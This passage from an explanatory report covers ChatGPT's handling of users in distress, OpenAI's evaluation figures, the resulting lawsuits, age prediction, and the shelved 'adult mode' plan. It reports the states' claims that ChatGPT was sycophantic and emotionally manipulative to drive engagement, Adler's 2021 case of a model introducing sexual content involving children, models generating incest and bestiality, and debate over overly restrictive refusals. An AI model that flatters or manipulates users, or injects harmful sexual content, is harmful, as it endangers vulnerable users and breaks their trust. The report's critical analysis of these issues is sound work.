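Teenagers also see regular reminders that ChatGPT is an AI, though the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee researchers doubt that these help. Two months after the launch, eight state attorneys general argued that some of OpenAI's guardrails are easy to get around and that the company has not taken proper steps to find out which of its users are children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

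### How many people were in distress

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 to handle distress better. On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported how well the update worked and, unusually, estimated how many users needed it. It gave only percentages, so the headcounts below are based on ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 700 million that August and more than 900 million the following February.

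| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| People per week | 490,000 to 630,000 | 1.05 to 1.35 million | 1.05 to 1.35 million |
| Undesired replies, compared with GPT-4o (clinicians' ratings) | 39% fewer | 52% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Replies that met OpenAI's standard, August and October versions of GPT-5 (automated grading) | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
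| Estimated fall in substandard replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare. They are a small share of ChatGPT use, but more than a million people show signs of suicidal planning each week. Some people are counted in more than one category, so the headcounts can't be added together. OpenAI also warned that a detector for something this rare will flag some people who are fine, as a screening test for a rare disease does. The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone's mental health worse.

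OpenAI tested the update on conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies, comparing the new model with earlier ones. For each of the three areas, an automated grader also scored replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations against OpenAI's written descriptions of good and bad behaviour. These scores aren't failure rates in everyday use, and the 9% failure rate for suicidal conversations applies only to the difficult cases tested.

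The 27% in the table is for the 15 August version of GPT-5. On 26 August, OpenAI was presenting GPT-5 as a clear improvement on GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. It may have been one, but it still fell short in nearly three-quarters of the hard cases by the standard OpenAI adopted two months later.

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies, so they often differed about what ChatGPT should have said. If they had flipped coins to decide whether each reply was acceptable, they would have agreed half the time. OpenAI reported the clinicians' results only as percentage reductions, so a halving of undesired replies could mean a drop from 60% to 30% or from 6% to 3%, and the second would be far more reassuring.

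Outsiders could not check any of this. OpenAI wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them, chose the test conversations, built the grader, and kept the evaluations for internal use. The real conversations are private for good reason, but OpenAI could have let independent researchers run the artificial tests. A perfect score would show that the model replied as OpenAI's advisers wanted, but not whether people were better off.

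In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to its report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. Since August 2026, its system cards have also included results on difficult cases involving minors, covering self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods. Regular publication makes a decline in results easier to notice, though OpenAI still sets the standards.

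### The lawsuits by December 2026

In November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven newer cases asked for a single judge to handle their cases together with *Raine*. Five of the eight cases concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to the motion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Only two of the eight involved minors, so safeguards for teenagers would not address most of the cases.

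OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026 in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which covers 12 cases under the title Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. He also paused all the cases until a coordination judge took over, including the Raines' case, which had been filed first and which OpenAI had already answered.

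Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court has since taken charge of the litigation. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported from a July hearing that there were about two dozen suits, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the cases could last for years. Microsoft is also a defendant. In August, Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and warned them to work together without undue delay, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

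Four more private suits followed in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father spoke to the broadcaster KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026. By then there was no reported ruling on whether OpenAI is liable in any of the coordinated cases.

In a related federal case, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit or pause it for the California proceeding. His ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide who is right.

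States have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, on 1 June 2026, accusing the company of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits in their own courts. They rely mainly on consumer protection law and argue that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it wasn't. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. They also object to its collection of children's data.

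The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Their central claim may be easier to prove than the Raines', because a state can generally show that a company misled consumers without showing that its product caused a particular death. OpenAI's admission about long conversations could support the claim that ChatGPT was less safe than the company had suggested, but it could also make it harder to argue that OpenAI was still hiding that risk after August 2025.

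*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its protections for teenagers and saying that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity. The company also said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. That figure is probably correct but somewhat beside the point, because an average shows little about the heaviest users, and Adam Raine was one of them, according to his parents.

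## Age prediction and the plan to relax limits for adults

Three weeks after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced different rules for teenagers and adults. Altman wrote in a 16 September essay, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), that three of the company's principles conflict: privacy, users' freedom and the protection of teenagers. For teenagers, OpenAI would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. It would let adults use ChatGPT the way they wanted "within very broad bounds of safety."

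Altman gave two examples. He said ChatGPT shouldn't flirt much by default but should do so with an adult who asks. It also shouldn't give instructions for suicide by default, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. He said it shouldn't flirt with teenagers or help them write such a story.

Altman rightly called the story a much more difficult example. Pederson (2025) objected to it in the Los Angeles Times piece *A bad reason for ChatGPT to talk about suicide*. A novelist has a good reason to want this help, and ChatGPT can write a convincing scene without describing a usable method. But someone in crisis can also say they are writing a novel, and OpenAI can infer little about a person's state of mind from their age.

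Under these rules, a 16-year-old and a 36-year-old should get opposite answers to some requests. That requires OpenAI to know each user's age, but people can lie about it when they sign up.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

*Age prediction* means estimating from account and usage signals whether a user is under 18. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day as Altman's essay, OpenAI announced that it was building such a system. It admitted that predicting age would sometimes be difficult even for the most advanced systems. If OpenAI wasn't confident about someone's age, it would give them the under-18 version and let adults prove their age.

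The rollout began on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age of the account, the times of day they are active, their usage over time and the age they gave. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics they talk about. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, or OpenAI has too little information to be confident, ChatGPT restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play, depictions of self-harm and some other content. The estimate can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for months without these restrictions may suddenly get them.

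An adult whom ChatGPT has wrongly classified as a teenager can appeal through Persona, an outside company that verifies identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says it receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never the image, which Persona deletes within seven days. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. Anyone who refuses to verify their age can keep using ChatGPT with the teenage restrictions.

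Some adults ended up in the teenagers' version, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints that proving their age invaded their privacy. Altman had conceded in September that asking for ID would compromise adults' privacy, but thought the tradeoff worthwhile. OpenAI restricts these adults to protect children, not for the adults' own good, so the restriction isn't paternalism, although the adults lose the same freedom as they would if it were.

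### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors and 900 to adults. A model scores each account from 0 to 100, where a higher score means the user is more likely to be a minor. ChatGPT restricts every account at or above some threshold. The invented numbers below show what happens when OpenAI moves that threshold.

| Threshold | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | All mistakes |
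|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 9 of 900 (1%) | 39 of 1,000 (3.9%) |
| 50 | 12 of 100 (12%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 57 of 1,000 (5.7%) |
| 30 | 4 of 100 (4%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 184 of 1,000 (18.4%) |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 protects eight more minors and restricts 135 more adults. That may still be the right choice, because a wrongly restricted adult can take a selfie to prove their age, while a 14-year-old who has the adult version has no reason to report the mistake. OpenAI's promise to play it safe when in doubt means choosing a low threshold. It would need a better model to reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

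The table also shows why a single error rate can mislead. Because adults far outnumber minors, the threshold of 70 produces the fewest mistakes overall even though it misses the most minors.

The press has reported two error rates for OpenAI's system, and they probably measure different things. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to both Sherwood News and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The Decoder adds that this was the rate "at times" and that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. If the rate applied to all of them, about 12 million would get the adult version.

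The other figure is about 10%, which The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives as the error rate in internal testing. The article says that roughly one in ten users could therefore be misclassified, but not whether they would be adults mistaken for minors or minors mistaken for adults. If the 10% covers all users, most of the errors could be adults mistaken for minors, and both figures could be correct.

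OpenAI could settle this by publishing both rates, but it hadn't done so when it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, complained about the missing figures.

Torney's organization, Common Sense Media, then ran its own test for *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and used them as young adolescents might. Over seven days, they sent roughly 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents. None of the accounts moved to the teenagers' version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT replied to them as 13-year-olds.

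A one-week test of a few accounts can't establish an error rate, and the system may need a longer history before it overrides the age a user gave. But saying "I'm 13" is about as strong a hint as a user can give, so this result is hard to reconcile with a policy of defaulting to the safer version when in doubt.

### The October 2025 announcement

Altman announced the plan to relax ChatGPT's limits in a post on 14 October 2025, three months before age prediction began to roll out. Global Nerdy's *OpenAI finally figured out what REALLY we want in an AI chatbot* reproduces the post. Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many users who had no such problems. He said the company had since managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases.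 Within weeks, he wrote, a new version would have more of what people liked about GPT-4o and would act like a friend if a user wanted that. In December, OpenAI would allow "erotica for verified adults."

In a May 2024 document, OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow erotica and other adult content. Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, told NPR that OpenAI wanted people to have "maximum control" as long as they didn't break the law or violate other people's rights, but that sexual deepfakes were out of the question (Michigan Public, 2024). In February 2025, OpenAI changed the Model Spec to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company described this as a move away from "AI paternalism".

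Altman offered no evidence for the October post's surprising claim about mental health, though the test results that OpenAI published on 27 October gave it some support. The claim also has some outside support, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT lab behind the earlier study of heavy users found significant improvement in conversations simulating mental health crises.

Even so, these tests measured how a relatively restrictive ChatGPT replied. Altman proposed to loosen the restrictions and bring back some of GPT-4o's manner, so good results for the cautious version don't show that a warmer one would be safe. OpenAI would have had to test the new version and erotic conversations separately.

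Altman also wrote that ChatGPT would act like a friend only for users who wanted it, "not because we are usage-maxxing". That same month, an internal memo set a target for more daily users. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Decoder, that Altman had suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) notes in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that Altman had told an interviewer in August he was proud that OpenAI hadn't added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. He said then that such things would raise revenue but conflict with the company's long-term goal, and erotic text presents the same temptation.

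The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* quotes the clarification Altman posted after a day of criticism. He wrote that erotica was just one example of more freedom for adults, and that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world." He compared the plan to age ratings for films. He said OpenAI still wouldn't allow things that harm others, and would treat users in a mental health crisis "very different from users who are not." It would also try to help people reach their long-term goals "without being paternalistic."

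OpenAI has to recognize people in crisis before it can treat them differently, and The Daily Beast noted that Altman didn't explain how it would recognize them. OpenAI can ask for a passport when its age estimate is uncertain, but no document proves that someone isn't in crisis, and many people in crisis would say they were fine.

### Should ChatGPT write erotica for adults?

Erotica is legal in many countries, and many adults read it without harming themselves or anyone else. If an adult may buy an erotic novel, it isn't obvious why a company should refuse to help them write one. Broad restrictions also affect a lot of ordinary fiction, since love stories often include sex and serious novels often include violence or suicide. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 1% of users show signs of the problems the restrictions were meant to address, but the restrictions limit what everyone else can do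 too.

Adults can also get erotica from other chatbots if OpenAI refuses to provide it. xAI's Grok already offered a sexualized companion called Ani, and people used Character.AI and Replika for romance. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI had probably seen strong demand and might be trying to keep users who would otherwise go to such services. OpenAI's refusal may leave users worse off if they go to a less careful company, although any company could use this argument to justify selling almost anything.

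Privacy is a reason both for and against the plan. In his September essay, Altman argued that conversations with AI deserve protection like that for conversations with a doctor or lawyer, which fits the view that an adult's fantasies are none of OpenAI's business. But to get erotica under this plan, an adult might first have to show a company their face or passport, even though they would rather nobody knew about the request.

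Altman's comparison with films leaves out the main worry, which is attachment. Unlike a film, a chatbot can reply, remember what the user said last week and adapt to them. A user who gets sexual attention from the same chatbot that comforts them after work may become much more attached to it than anyone does to a film.

DT Next's *Moral hazard* reprints a New York Times essay by Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI. Adler writes that in 2021 he found that a customer's text role-playing game, which ran on OpenAI's models, kept turning into sexual fantasy. Some of the fantasies involved children or violent abduction, and sometimes the AI introduced the sexual content. One analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd." OpenAI banned erotic uses after months of debate. Adler writes that the problem was users' intense emotional attachment to chatbots,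 which could make volatile sexual exchanges dangerous for people struggling with their mental health, and that OpenAI lacked the tools to manage this.

Adler wanted OpenAI, if it believed it had fixed the problem, to prove it and to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. Adler wasn't asking for a permanent ban. Adler thought the estimates of 27 October were a small step, but complained that OpenAI had left out the earlier figures that would show whether things had improved. Even with those figures, a change in the share of users in distress could have causes unrelated to ChatGPT. Still, Adler's request was modest, given that OpenAI was about to remove safeguards because it said the danger had passed.

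According to Fortune (2025), the investor Mark Cuban predicted that parents wouldn't trust the age checks and would send their children to other chatbots. He also thought that nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots could be, and that erotic chats might therefore harm young adults, who would pass even a perfect age check.

### Two delays and an indefinite hold

Adults got the more personable ChatGPT, beginning with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but erotica, which the press and OpenAI's staff called "adult mode", didn't arrive in December. That month Fidji Simo said she expected it in the first quarter of 2026, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Brings Age Prediction On ChatGPT To Reduce Exposure To Adult Content*.

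OpenAI had recruited an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise it on decisions like this one. Keegan notes in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues* that the company named the council's eight members on the day of Altman's October post. Staff hadn't known the post was coming. In January the company briefed the council on adult mode, and the members unanimously opposed it. The Decoder reports that they expected it to foster unhealthy dependence and minors to get around the age checks. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach," thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

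By then OpenAI had told the council it meant to go ahead. A company doesn't have to follow its advisers, and a panel on wellbeing might well give too little weight to what adults want. But if OpenAI had wanted the council's advice to affect the decision, it should have asked before Altman publicly promised the feature.

Some employees had similar worries, including about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and the loss of real relationships. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy and had raised concerns about adult mode, lost her job early in 2026. TechRadar reports that OpenAI attributed this to an allegation of discrimination and said it was unrelated to her objections, while Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". The public evidence doesn't show who is right.

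The plan had become narrower. Engadget reported in *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* that adult mode would produce erotic text but no explicit images, audio or video, and that a spokesperson called this smut rather than pornography. In early March OpenAI delayed adult mode again, saying it wanted to work on other products first. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but that "getting the experience right will take more time", as Futurism reported.

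On 26 March 2026, news outlets cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release such a product. Adler had asked for something similar five months earlier.

The Financial Times, as summarized by The Next Web, gave other reasons. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to make them produce it reliably. When trained on data that included sexual material, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, which the engineers struggled to filter out. Adler's team had a similar problem in 2021. Some employees also doubted that erotica fit OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity.

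Investors questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) links their concern to Grok, which people had used to make fake sexual images of real people, including children. The comparison is loose because adult mode wouldn't have made images, but investors may have expected the public to draw the comparison anyway. OpenAI was also dropping side projects and had announced that week that it would close its video app, Sora.

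The errors in age prediction mattered so much partly because of how OpenAI had planned to use it. Altman had promised erotica to "verified" adults, which normally means adults who have shown ID, but The Next Web reports that the company relied on age prediction rather than hard identity checks. If OpenAI had asked everyone who wanted erotica for ID, a 15-year-old whom the model took for an adult would still have needed an adult's document. An ID requirement would have put off many adults, and some teenagers would have got through with a parent's passport, but it would have kept out most of the minors whom the model misses.

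OpenAI hasn't revived the plan. In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported that ChatGPT could still refuse sexually explicit requests and that OpenAI had neither set a launch date for adult mode nor ruled it out (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). There was no sign of a launch by early December. When OpenAI introduced age prediction in January, it said the system would also help it treat adults like adults. The system is still running, and so far it has probably been most noticeable to adults it mistook for teenagers.
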